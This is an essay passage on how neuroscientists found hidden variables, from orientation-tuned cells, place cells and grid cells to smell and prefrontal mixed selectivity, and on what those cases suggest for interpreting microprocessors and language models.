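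Michael Yartsev, who studies bats, takes a different position in his 2026 article *Natural behavior is what you do, not just where you are*. Froemke says its thesis resembles that of Krakauer and colleagues, who count an activity as behaviour only if an investigation shows how it helps the animal survive in its native habitat. Yartsev also co-wrote *Natural behavior is the language of the brain* (Miller, Gire and colleagues, 2022), whose title makes the commitment to natural behaviour plain. If Yartsev is right, natural behaviour remains a usable guide to what a brain does, and the title of his 2026 article suggests that an animal could show it in a laboratory too.

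Froemke's doubts concern the whole animal and do not necessarily apply to its parts. Human beings have no single way of life, but their vestibulo-ocular reflex still has to keep the image on the retina steady when they turn their heads. A physiologist can define that task, measure the reflex's errors and say what perfect performance would be. This is harder for brain areas that people use for many different tasks, including those that psychologists study with lists of words.

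## Variables that were known beforehand and variables that had to be found

Before anyone recorded from the owl's delay lines, earphone experiments had shown that the bird uses timing. According to the pessimistic argument as first stated, this advance knowledge helped make the explanation possible. But some of the best-known discoveries in neuroscience happened without it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing a cat round spots when they found that cells in V1 respond to lines. Place cells and grid cells also turned up in recordings not designed to find them.

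### The edge of a slide

In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel planned to extend their colleague Stephen Kuffler's work from the eye to the brain. Kuffler had shown that an output cell of the retina responds to light in a small central region, and that light in the surrounding ring has the opposite effect. Hubel and Wiesel would use the small spots of light Kuffler had used to map the receptive fields of cells in the cat's visual cortex and look for further processing. They had no particular result in mind. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that they had no preconceptions about what these cells might do in an animal's daily life.

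For about a month Hubel and Wiesel varied the size and position of spots and rings, and the cells did not respond. Then they were able to record from one cell for nine hours. For the first three or four hours it gave only some vague responses, but as they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide, not the dot, had triggered it by casting a faint, straight shadow on the retina, and the cell responded only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles. Wiesel, interviewed at 97 for Nautilus' *The accident that led to machines that can see*, remembered that they could not reproduce the response at first, and succeeded when they thought of turning the slide.

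Round spots could not have revealed orientation directly, because a disc looks the same however it is turned. Hubel's sketch of the wiring also suggests why spots were so ineffective. Suppose a cortical cell adds up the signals of ten cells whose receptive fields lie along a line, and fires only when at least five of them are active. A spot, or a bar crossing the line at right angles, activates only one or two. A bar lying along the line activates all ten. Uniform light has little effect because the responses from each cell's centre and surround nearly cancel.

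Once Hubel and Wiesel had guessed that the angle of a line mattered, they could vary it systematically. A line at 90 degrees to a cell's preferred angle had no effect wherever they put it, and with a slide projector they could determine a typical cell's preferred angle to within 5 or 10 degrees. They found further preferences by varying other properties of the line. About half of the cells they called complex responded much better to movement in one direction than in the other, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of cells in the area responded less when the line grew too long.

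Hubel and Wiesel still took months to convince themselves that they were not seeing an optical artefact. Hubel thought the most persuasive evidence came from recording several cells in one pass of the electrode and finding different preferred angles, which a fault in the optics was unlikely to produce. They also recorded three early cells in a row with the same preferred angle, but neither they nor a distinguished visitor realised this implied that cells with the same preference lie together in columns.

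In 1981 Hubel said the exact connections behind orientation tuning were still unknown. In 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso recorded from pairs of cells, one in the thalamus and one in the cortex, and found that the connections largely matched the proposed row of inputs. Researchers could therefore explain part of the circuit even though they had discovered its variable, orientation, by accident.

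### Eight cells out of 76

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky also began without a narrow hypothesis. Burgess (2014) writes in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that O'Keefe favoured a broad survey of how a brain system behaves during normal activity, because so little was known about how the brain works. Surgeons had found that removing the hippocampus and surrounding tissue caused severe amnesia, so memory was the obvious subject.

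O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded from 23 rats on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, with a curtain on three sides. They watched the rats walk, eat, groom and sleep, and also played clicks and whistles, moved a striped board, offered odours, and touched the rats all over. They recorded 76 units, each a set of spikes that appeared to come from one cell. Of these, 21 fired with movement, 14 with arousal or attention, and 2 in ways related to what the rat expected. They could not interpret 31. The remaining 8 fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing in a particular direction.

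Eight units out of 76 is, as a count alone, weak evidence for a theory of the hippocampus, particularly since O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had tried so many stimuli and behaviours. The clearest of the eight fired only when someone was holding the rat lightly but firmly by the shoulders. O'Keefe was impressed partly because the last seven cells he recorded were all of this kind, which suggested to him that the electrodes had at last reached the right spot. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called their evidence preliminary. They had rotated the platform, switched off noisy machines and darkened part of the view, without finding which cue made a cell's firing depend on the rat's location.

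Other researchers were very sceptical. A cell that fires in one corner might be responding to a smell there, or to something the rat does there. O'Keefe's longer paper of 1976 set out four explanations, which Sane (2021), in *Teaching Principles of Place Cells*, goes through in turn:

- the cell responds to a simple sensory cue;
- it responds to a cue only while the rat performs a certain behaviour;
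- it responds to stimuli that arrive in a certain order;
- it signals the rat's position on an internal map.

To decide between them, experimenters had to control every cue to location. In *Hippocampal Place Units in the Freely Moving Rat*, O'Keefe and Conway (1978) hung black curtains around a T-shaped maze and gave the rat four cues: a dim light, a white card, a fan and a buzzer. Between trials they rotated the maze and all four cues together, so the rat could not rely on distant landmarks or the Earth's magnetic field. They swapped the maze's arms to rule out scent marks. Sometimes they turned the starting arm around, so that the rat had to turn left instead of right to reach its food.

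O'Keefe and Conway tested twelve cells extensively, and the firing locations of all twelve moved with the four cues. When they removed some of the cues, they found that some cells depended on only one or two. Others kept firing in the right place as long as any two of the four remained, so no single sight or sound could explain their firing. The variable was location, which the rat could work out in more than one way. They usually ran each of these tests only once per cell, so the case rests more on the pattern across cells than on any individual result.

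Location differs from the variables in the owl because no sense organ receives it directly. O'Keefe could record where a rat was, but could control its sense of location only indirectly, by moving the cues. Sane lists later reports that the firing of these cells also depends on tastes, sounds, goals, past experience and the passage of time.

### A pattern larger than the box

May-Britt and Edvard Moser wanted to find where place cells in the hippocampus get their spatial signal. They turned to the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Earlier recordings there had found only weak tuning to location. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* explains that the electrodes had been in a part that feeds a less spatially precise region of the hippocampus. The neuroanatomist Menno Witter helped the Mosers identify the part that feeds the most precise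 region.

There they found cells that fired at several separate places in the box. According to Burgess, there were signs of regular spacing, but the standard box held too few firing locations for anyone to be sure. Bill Skaggs suggested using a larger enclosure. In 2005 Torkel Hafting, the Mosers and colleagues reported that in the larger enclosure each cell's firing locations formed a grid of equilateral triangles across the whole floor, even though the rats wandered irregularly in search of food.

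The size of the box mattered because it determined how many firing locations a recording could show. In a triangular grid with spacing *a*, each location takes up an area of (√3/2)*a*². Dobbs, in *Grid Cells*, gives a spacing of about 50 centimetres for the cell illustrated in the 2005 paper, or about 0.22 square metres per location. A box 1 metre square would contain between four and five locations on average, and a circular enclosure 2 metres across would contain about 14. The most obvious sign of a triangular grid is a firing location surrounded by six equally distant neighbours. All seven would fit in the small box only if one of them lay almost exactly in the middle.

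Jeffery saw such cells before the Mosers did. In *Unweaving the Cognitive Map* (2024), she describes working in O'Keefe's laboratory in 1994 and recording cells that each fired at several evenly spaced locations. She thought this odd, filed the recordings and moved on. She suspects that several others exploring the same region had seen similar activity without recognising it as part of a larger pattern.

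The full pattern needs surprisingly few numbers. Every firing location **p** is given by

**p** = **p**<sub>0</sub> + *a*(*m***u** + *n***v**),

where **p**<sub>0</sub> is any one of the locations, *m* and *n* are whole numbers, and **u** and **v** are directions 60 degrees apart. Two numbers fix **p**<sub>0</sub>, one fixes the spacing and one the angle of the grid. Listing 14 firing locations separately would take 28 numbers, and the list would be no help in predicting where the cell will fire in a still larger enclosure.

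Controlled experiments confirmed some of this description and showed the limits of the rest. The angle of the grid follows landmarks, as the firing locations of place cells do. Nearby cells have similar spacing and angle and differ mainly in **p**<sub>0</sub>. When Caswell Barry, Robin Hayman and colleagues stretched a familiar box, the grids stretched too, but by less than the walls had moved. Jeffery had advised against the experiment because she doubted it would show any effect.

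When Jeffery's group let rats climb through a three-dimensional lattice, the cells still fired in separate, evenly distributed patches, but the patches no longer formed a regular pattern. Researchers in Nachum Ulanovsky's laboratory found only local order among the patches in flying bats. Jeffery now wonders whether the symmetry matters to the cells' function at all. The four-number formula describes these cells well on a flat floor, but it is not a general law of how the brain represents space.

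### Survey, guess and sweep

Each of these discoveries began with recordings made under fairly broad conditions. Someone then noticed something odd and guessed at a variable, and later experiments varied it systematically while holding other things constant.

| | What they varied at first | What they were looking for | What they found | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | size and position of spots | processing beyond what the retina does | response to a line at one angle | turned, moved and lengthened lines |
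| Place cells | sounds, sights, smells, touch, behaviour | no single hypothesis | firing tied to location | rotated and removed controlled cues |
| Grid cells | the rat's position in a box | the source of the place signal | several firing locations, then a grid | enlarged and stretched the enclosure |

Lettvin and colleagues had found the frog's convexity detectors in much the same way, by trying many objects. Controlled stimuli are still essential, but they come late in this sequence. The simple stimuli that Rust and Movshon prefer are best suited to the last stage, when an experimenter already has a candidate variable and needs to separate it from everything that normally varies with it.

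The last stage also guards against coincidence. With 76 units and dozens of stimuli and behaviours, some cells will appear to prefer something by chance. If each of 76 unresponsive cells had, to take an invented figure, a 10 per cent chance of seeming to favour one location, we should expect seven or eight apparent place cells, about as many as O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found. This is why the 1978 experiment, in which all twelve cells followed the rotated cues, was stronger evidence than the original count.

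A variable discovered in one animal can guide research on another. James Ranck discovered cells in the rat that fire when the head points in a particular direction. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported activity in the fruit fly's brain that moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns. They already knew what such a signal might look like. The fly's circuit is also small enough to trace from cell to cell, and over the next few years researchers identified neurons that push the activity around the ring when the fly turns. This is among the most complete accounts of an internal variable in any brain, though the variable was first found through recordings, before anyone could explain it.

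These cases show that researchers don't have to know the variable before they begin, but even the surveys relied on some prior knowledge. Hubel knew that the cells received signals from the eyes, and he could show the cat any image he liked. O'Keefe knew from earlier work on brain damage that the hippocampus might matter for navigation. The variables they found were also easy to recognise, since anyone can see that a line is tilted or that a rat is in the corner.

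### Smell

Deciding what to vary is harder for smell. A pure tone has a frequency and a loudness, and an experimenter can adjust either smoothly. Odour molecules have no agreed scale. Chemists can compute thousands of properties of a molecule, such as its weight or the arrangement of its charges, but a small change to a molecule can alter its smell a great deal and a large one hardly at all. Carvone, for example, comes in two mirror-image forms with the same atoms and bonds, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

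One approach is to start from what people report. In 2013 Jason Castro, Arvind Ramanathan and Chakra Chennubhotla analysed an older set of ratings, in which a panel had judged how well each of 146 descriptions applied to each of 144 odours. They approximated this table of numbers, *X*, as the product of two smaller tables,

*X* ≈ *WH*,

with no negative entries in either. Each column of *W* is a bundle of descriptions that tend to go together, and *H* gives the amount of each bundle in every odour. Because the amounts cannot be negative, an odour can only be built by adding bundles, never by subtracting one. Castro and his colleagues settled on ten bundles, including fragrant, woody, minty, lemon and decayed, and found that most odours belonged mainly to one of them.

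The number ten depends on the odours and words that went into the table. A different panel, or a vocabulary with more words for meat or smoke, might give a different number. In 2018 Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee argued that odours fit a curved space with only three dimensions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because ten is the number of embedding dimensions and three is the number of intrinsic dimensions, as with Perich's origami crane.

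A larger dispute began in 2014, when Caroline Bushdid, Leslie Vosshall and colleagues estimated that people can distinguish at least a trillion smells. They mixed 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a collection of 128 and asked 26 volunteers to pick the odd one out of three vials. Most volunteers could tell two mixtures apart if the mixtures shared less than about half of their ingredients. The team then calculated how many mixtures could exist without any two sharing more than that.

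Markus Meister objected in 2015 that the calculation was wrong because it assumed that smells occupy a space with a great many dimensions. The same assumption would fail for colour. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 30 lights from 128, but each mixture affects the eye through only three kinds of cone cell, so counting mixtures with different ingredients would vastly overstate the number of colours people can see. Meister separated the dimensions of the physical stimulus from those of the neural response and of perception. Humans have roughly 400 kinds of working odour receptor, which limits how many dimensions the neural response can have but does not reveal how many perception has.

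In 2023 Brian Lee, Alexander Wiltschko and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how molecules smell, without choosing the dimensions beforehand. They used about 5,000 molecules that perfumers and flavour chemists had labelled with words such as "fruity". The network received each molecule as a diagram of atoms and bonds. In learning to predict the labels, it assigned each molecule a position in a space of a few hundred dimensions, which the researchers called the principal odor map. On 400 molecules it had not seen, its descriptions were closer to a trained panel's average than the median panellist's were.

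Also in 2023, Wesley Qian and colleagues, including Wiltschko, reported that molecules near one another on the map tend to be separated by few of the chemical reactions that occur in living things. The map also helped predict neural responses in several species. If this holds up, the map reflects some of the chemical order that noses evolved to detect, and not just how perfumers describe smells. In 2025 Gary Tom and colleagues built on the map to predict how similar two mixtures smell, since most natural odours are mixtures.

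The learned map supports the idea that one can find a useful representation of smell without knowing its variables in advance. But a chemist can't measure a new molecule's position along the map's axes directly, as one measures an angle with a protractor, and has to run the network to find it.

Researchers have explained much of the olfactory circuit even though they disagree about how many dimensions smell has. In 1991 Linda Buck and Richard Axel identified a large family of receptor genes in the rat. Later work established that each sensory neuron in the mouse's nose generally uses one kind of receptor, and that neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same few spots in the brain, called glomeruli. A fruit fly has only about 50 glomeruli. Experimenters can use them as coordinates, describing an odour by how strongly it activates each glomerulus rather than by how it smells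 to a person.

In 2010 Shawn Olsen, Vikas Bhandawat and Rachel Wilson used odours that excited only one of the fly's channels, then added others that excited many. They could describe the next cell in a channel with the rule

*r* = *r*<sub>max</sub> *x*<sup>1.5</sup> / (σ<sup>1.5</sup> + *x*<sup>1.5</sup> + *s*<sup>1.5</sup>),

where *x* is the firing rate of the sensory neurons in that channel, *s* grows with the activity of all the channels together, and *r*<sub>max</sub> and σ are constants. Take an illustrative *r*<sub>max</sub> of 150 spikes per second and a σ of 10. An input of 20 spikes per second produces 111 spikes per second when nothing else is active, but only 47 when *s* is 30. The cell therefore responds less to its own channel when the odour excites many others. This is the same kind of normalization as in V1.

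Deeper in the fly's brain, each of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells per side receives signals from about seven glomeruli. Sophie Caron, Axel and colleagues reported in 2013 that the combinations looked random, although later wiring diagrams showed some structure. We wouldn't expect a cell with random inputs to track a quantity that has a name. Researchers can still explain the arrangement, because different odours activate different small sets of Kenyon cells, and a fly can learn to approach or avoid an odour by changing the connections from the cells that odour activates.

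The fly's olfactory system has 50 input variables, far more than the owl's two, but the same short rule applies to many of them. The mammalian olfactory cortex is much less well understood. Researchers know which receptors feed into it, but they cannot explain from the activity of cortical cells why one molecule smells of mint and another of smoke.

### Cells that respond to combinations

The prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps animals keep information in mind and follow rules, presents another difficulty. Experimenters who study it often design the task, so they know every variable in it, but they still find cells that do not track any single variable.

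In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made of 237 neurons in two monkeys. A monkey saw two different pictures, one after the other, chosen from a set of four. After a delay it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or looked at the two pictures in the order it had seen them. The 12 possible ordered pairs and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

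A cell with pure selectivity would respond to only one task variable, such as which picture came first. A cell with linear mixed selectivity would respond to several, but their effects would add together. Rigotti and colleagues found many cells with nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Such a cell might fire for a picture of a flower only if the flower came second and the monkey would later have to recall the order.

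This makes the cells much harder to summarise. If the effects added up, eight numbers would describe a cell's responses in all 24 conditions: one baseline rate, three numbers for each of the two picture positions and one for the kind of test. If every combination can have its own effect, a full description needs 24 numbers, one per condition. With ten yes-or-no variables, the additive description needs 11 numbers and the full one needs 1,024.

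Nonlinear mixing may be useful to the brain. Suppose an animal should respond when exactly one of two yes-or-no variables, *A* and *B*, is true. If one cell fires for *A* and another for *B*, no weighted sum of the two can pick out those cases. Adding them gives 1 when only one variable is true, but 2 when both are. A third cell that fires only when both are true solves this, because *A* + *B* − 2*AB* equals 1 when exactly one variable is true and 0 otherwise. In general, the more dimensions the activity occupies, the more ways a later cell can sort the conditions with a weighted sum.

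Rigotti and colleagues counted how many of the possible sortings a simple readout could perform and used that count to infer the dimension of the activity. The dimension was close to its maximum of 24 when the monkeys answered correctly and dropped when they made mistakes, even though the activity still carried information about the pictures. This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixing to do the task, but the evidence is a correlation, since nobody removed the mixing to see what happened. In the reaching data of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, one monkey's activity used only about half of the dimensions that the task allowed.

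In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported a more orderly arrangement in another part of the frontal lobe, the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons fell into groups that were each associated with particular decision variables. The amount of mixed selectivity may depend on the area, the species and the task, so finding it in one place does not show that the whole frontal cortex works that way.

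### A weaker premise

The claim that the variable had to be known in advance is too strong. In each of the celebrated explanations, researchers either knew the relevant variable or could find it, and they could describe it with a few numbers. One angle describes a cell's preferred line, two coordinates give a rat's place on a floor, and four numbers specify a grid.

The first part is arguably now true by definition, since nobody would call a circuit explained without knowing what it tracks, but a circuit could fail the second part. The fly's olfactory system meets the second part in a modified form, because it has many channels but a short rule describes how each one behaves. The prefrontal cells in Rigotti's data come close to failing the second part, even though the experimenters had chosen every variable in the task.

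It is hard to know beforehand whether a variable can be found. Hubel and Wiesel might have given up on their cell after the first three hours, and Jeffery recorded what was probably a grid cell eleven years before anyone published the pattern. People notice lines and triangles easily, but they could miss a variable with no familiar shape even when it is present in their recordings. Machine learning may help find such variables, as it did for smell. But placing a molecule on the odour map requires a trained network, and nobody has yet reduced the map to a description as short as the formula for a grid.

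## General-purpose systems: what is given and what is missing

When Hubel and Wiesel began recording from cells in cats, they did not know what the cells tracked, but they knew the cells helped a cat see. A microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, has no task until somebody loads a program. In that respect, it resembles a general-purpose language model more closely than an owl or a toad does. And because engineers designed it, they can check any explanation of it against what they already know.

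### Three video games and 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a chip as if it were an animal's brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Commodore 64 home computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from one, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

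Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall, treated each game as a behaviour, and then applied standard neuroscience methods. A good explanation would have resembled what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next.

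In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start.

| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 | 11% |

Some of the 385 transistors each stopped only one game when disabled. The transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game, so Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". It might lead a neuroscientist to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

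Suppose a transistor helps carry a digit from one column of a sum to the next. If Donkey Kong needs that carry to start up and the other two games do not, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor's job is the same in every program. The result of the lesion depends on both what the transistor does and which operations the program uses, and an experimenter who knows neither cannot separate them.

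The counts also depend on the choice of games. A fourth game might need some of the transistors that had seemed specific to Donkey Kong, which would shorten that list, but it could not add any to it. If Jonas and Kording tested more games, the groups of 1,565 and 1,560 could only shrink, and the group of 385 could only grow.

Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves, counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single clear peak. They present five as examples, but none of these is directly related to brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

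Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for a few patterns that together accounted for the activity of all the transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders. Of the six patterns they extracted, two followed the phases of the chip's clock and a third followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. They recognised these by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Without those signals, an experimenter would have had six unlabelled curves. Even with them, Jonas and Kording learned little about how the chip processes information.

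### Were the games a fair test?

Krakauer and colleagues object that Jonas and Kording never studied a behaviour, only about ten seconds of the chip's activity with nobody playing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first note how the characters move, when the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick, then ask what the chip has to do to make this happen. In their view, even a complete recording of a full game would not have helped, because nobody had a hypothesis about the behaviour to test.

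SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) makes the related complaint that destroying transistors to see what happens to the video game Donkey Kong mixes two levels of description, rather like damaging someone's brain to see how well they can still play the game.

Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They write that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. They had practical reasons for leaving out a player. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play for long, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles the controls.

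A better behaviour would have helped, but choosing one requires some knowledge of the chip. An experimenter who makes the chip add numbers already knows that adding is one of its operations. Studying Donkey Kong being played would mainly reveal what the game requires, such as keeping track of the barrels. Programmers can meet those requirements on many different processors, so the engineer might end up understanding the game much better than the 6502.

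Lesions are more informative when the damaged part has its own function. In the thought experiment *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones without a proper picture all have damage to the video card. She correctly learns what the card is for, but not how it works. SelfAwarePatterns thinks brains are more like this than like the 6502, because damage to a particular region very often removes a particular ability. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, damage to neurons is also more likely to change behaviour subtly, whereas a damaged computer tends to either keep running or crash.

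Answering readers' questions in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said that neuroscientists too often fail to describe formally what a behaviour computes. He thought this might be acceptable for the early stages of hearing and vision but was a serious problem for more complex behaviour. This resembles the pessimistic account, although he did not say why the senses should be easier to understand.

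The chip nevertheless shows that being general-purpose does not by itself make a system incomprehensible. A microprocessor is about as general-purpose as a machine can be, and engineers understand it completely. They know its intermediate variables, which are binary digits held in named stores, and they can set the inputs of any part, such as an adder, and check its outputs. Jonas and Kording say that even someone working from the outside might find the adder if they understood binary code well and could control that part's inputs and outputs.

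### What comes with a language model

In a games console, the processor is separate from the program it runs, such as Donkey Kong. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled program, the form of a program that a machine runs directly, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. Researchers already understand the architecture, because people wrote the code for it, but they cannot read the parameters.

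Removing some of a language model's weights is then more like deleting lines of a game's code than like destroying transistors, so it may reveal more about particular tasks. How much it reveals depends on how many tasks use the same weights.

Researchers also know the training objective exactly. For a text of *N* tokens, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, the next-token loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>),

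where the sum runs over all the tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.1 would have added 2.3. Researchers can also calculate how a small change in any weight would change the loss. No biologist can write down what natural selection favoured in owls with anything like this precision.

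In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists several advantages he has over a neuroscientist besides full access to the activations and weights. His recordings have no noise, and he and his colleagues elsewhere can study the same network, so they can all refer to the same car-detecting unit. Image networks also reuse the same weights at many positions. By his count, this leaves about 1,000 distinct neurons to study in the early stages of one network, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. Language models similarly apply the same weights at every position in a text.

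Some of these advantages have limits. Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models private, so outsiders can see only what those models write. An experimenter can present any prompt but cannot present them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Prompts also have no natural equivalent of the angle of a grating, which an experimenter can vary smoothly.

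### What does not come with it

Nobody supplies the intermediate variables. In Olah's example, an artificial neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a dog's head, an ear, an eye, fur that parts in a certain way, or something unrelated that often appears alongside dogs. A physiologist with two candidate functions could design an experiment to decide between them. Olah says the difficulty comes earlier in artificial networks, because researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might perform.

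One common method avoids this problem by having the researcher choose the variable. A linear probe predicts a chosen property from a weighted sum of the model's activations,

*ŷ* = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations and the researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes the method as essentially equivalent to one that neuroscientists use on brain scans. A probe can show that the activations carry information about, say, whether a noun is plural. It cannot propose a property that nobody has thought of, and it does not show that the model uses the information. Jonas and Kording were in the same position when they matched their patterns to the chip's 25 known signals.

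The list of tasks is missing as well. Researchers can choose a task and look for the parts that affect it, but a part that matters for one task may have a more general role. Finding that Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor, for example, does not explain what the transistor does. Vilas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers located layers of a GPT model that carried factual information, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as expected. They suggest that the researchers may have misidentified what the layers do because they had not worked out, step by step, how the model produces its answer.

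Measuring how selective a unit is may not help much either. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews several studies of artificial networks in which strong tuning in single units was a poor guide to their importance. In some cases, stronger selectivity was associated with worse performance.

### Prediction as the single function

One reply is that a language model does have a single function, predicting text. This is plausible if functions come from a history of selection. Pretraining adjusts each weight to lower the prediction loss, so the weight's value results directly from selection for prediction.

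In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues used this idea to work out what mistakes language models would make. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task is common in text and when the input and the correct answer are likely pieces of text, even if the answer has nothing to do with probability.

Their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported the prediction. One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the method is the same for both.

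Bayes' rule shows why a predictor might behave like this:

*P*(answer | coded message) ∝ *P*(coded message | answer) × *P*(answer).

Suppose the model's imperfect decoding favours the correct but odd sentence by 100 to 1 over a more ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, the combined odds favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1. Weighting sentences by how common they are is sensible for predicting typical text, but it is a bad way to decode a message.

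In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model further trained to reason step by step before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the effect may be smaller in those.

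McCoy and colleagues predicted these errors without examining any activations, so knowing the objective clearly helps. But it is less useful for finding a circuit. An owl needs to know a mouse's direction to land on it, which gave experimenters a quantity to measure. A model predicting the next token needs different information from one sentence to the next, such as the subject of a verb, the total of a sum, or the murderer's name in a detective story.

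A language model's training loss is more like evolutionary fitness than like the function of the owl's timing pathway. Natural selection favours owls, frogs and moles that leave more offspring, but physiologists made progress by studying much more specific functions, such as measuring time differences of microseconds. Researchers studying a language model are given the training loss and have to find the more specific functions themselves.

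*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a talk by Olah, describes building a machine to stay in the air as long as possible. Better springs and parachutes bring progress for a while, but eventually the machine has to fly. Olah was arguing that, in the same way, good enough prediction comes to require understanding. The example also applies to investigating a finished machine, since someone who knows only that it was built to stay in the air does not know whether to look for a spring, a parachute or a wing.

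### One objective, many skills

Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model's ability to predict text consists of many separate skills, which it learns roughly in order of how often they are useful. They wanted to explain why loss falls as a smooth power law as models grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

Suppose the *k*th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*<sup>1+α</sup>, and that missing a skill costs the same amount on every token that needs it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the others, so the avoidable part of its loss is proportional to

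Σ<sub>k>n</sub> 1/*k*<sup>1+α</sup> ≈ 1/(α*n*<sup>α</sup>).

A model learns each skill all at once, but its total loss declines smoothly, and slowly, as *n* grows. With an illustrative α of 0.1, halving the avoidable loss takes about a thousand times as many skills.

The group also looked for skills in a small model with about 19 million weights. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, they calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. If two tokens gave similar lists of numbers, the model presumably used the same weights for both. Grouping the tokens by this similarity produced 400 clusters. One contained continuations of numbered sequences, and another contained line breaks in text of a fixed width.

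The researchers chose the number of clusters, so 400 is not a count of the model's skills. Similar gradients show that two predictions depend on the same weights, but not how those weights work. Still, the researchers did not have to name the skills in advance, so the method can suggest tasks that nobody had thought to test.

If skills are separable, researchers could study a language model as Ewert's group studied the toad, one function at a time while the others stay inactive. They would have better control than Ewert did, because they can return a model to exactly the same state before every trial. A behavioural generalist such as a rat, by contrast, gets hungry and remembers yesterday's experiment.

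Further training complicates the single function in another way. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. One standard method chooses weights that maximise

average reward − β × *D*(*p*, *p*<sub>0</sub>),

where the reward is a score from a second network trained on people's judgements, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities *p* have moved from the earlier model's *p*<sub>0</sub>, and β sets the penalty for moving. Developers also reward models for solving mathematics problems or writing programs that pass tests.

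A deployed model's weights have therefore been trained on several objectives in succession. Like the penguin's flippers, a component may have arisen for one purpose and now serve another. The later objectives are also harder to state. The next-token loss can be written in one line, but the reward used later in training may come from a network that nobody can fully describe.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and compression

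The number of skills matters for Lillicrap and Kording's argument that people understand a system only when they can describe it compactly. Their first example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, although people have long written instructional books about it. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good Go have a heavy tail, so a player who learns only a few of them still misses much of what matters.

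They attribute the difficulty partly to the number of possible games. If a realistic game of Go has 800 moves with 100 options each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. Picking out one of them takes about 5,300 yes-or-no questions, compared with 18 for tic-tac-toe.

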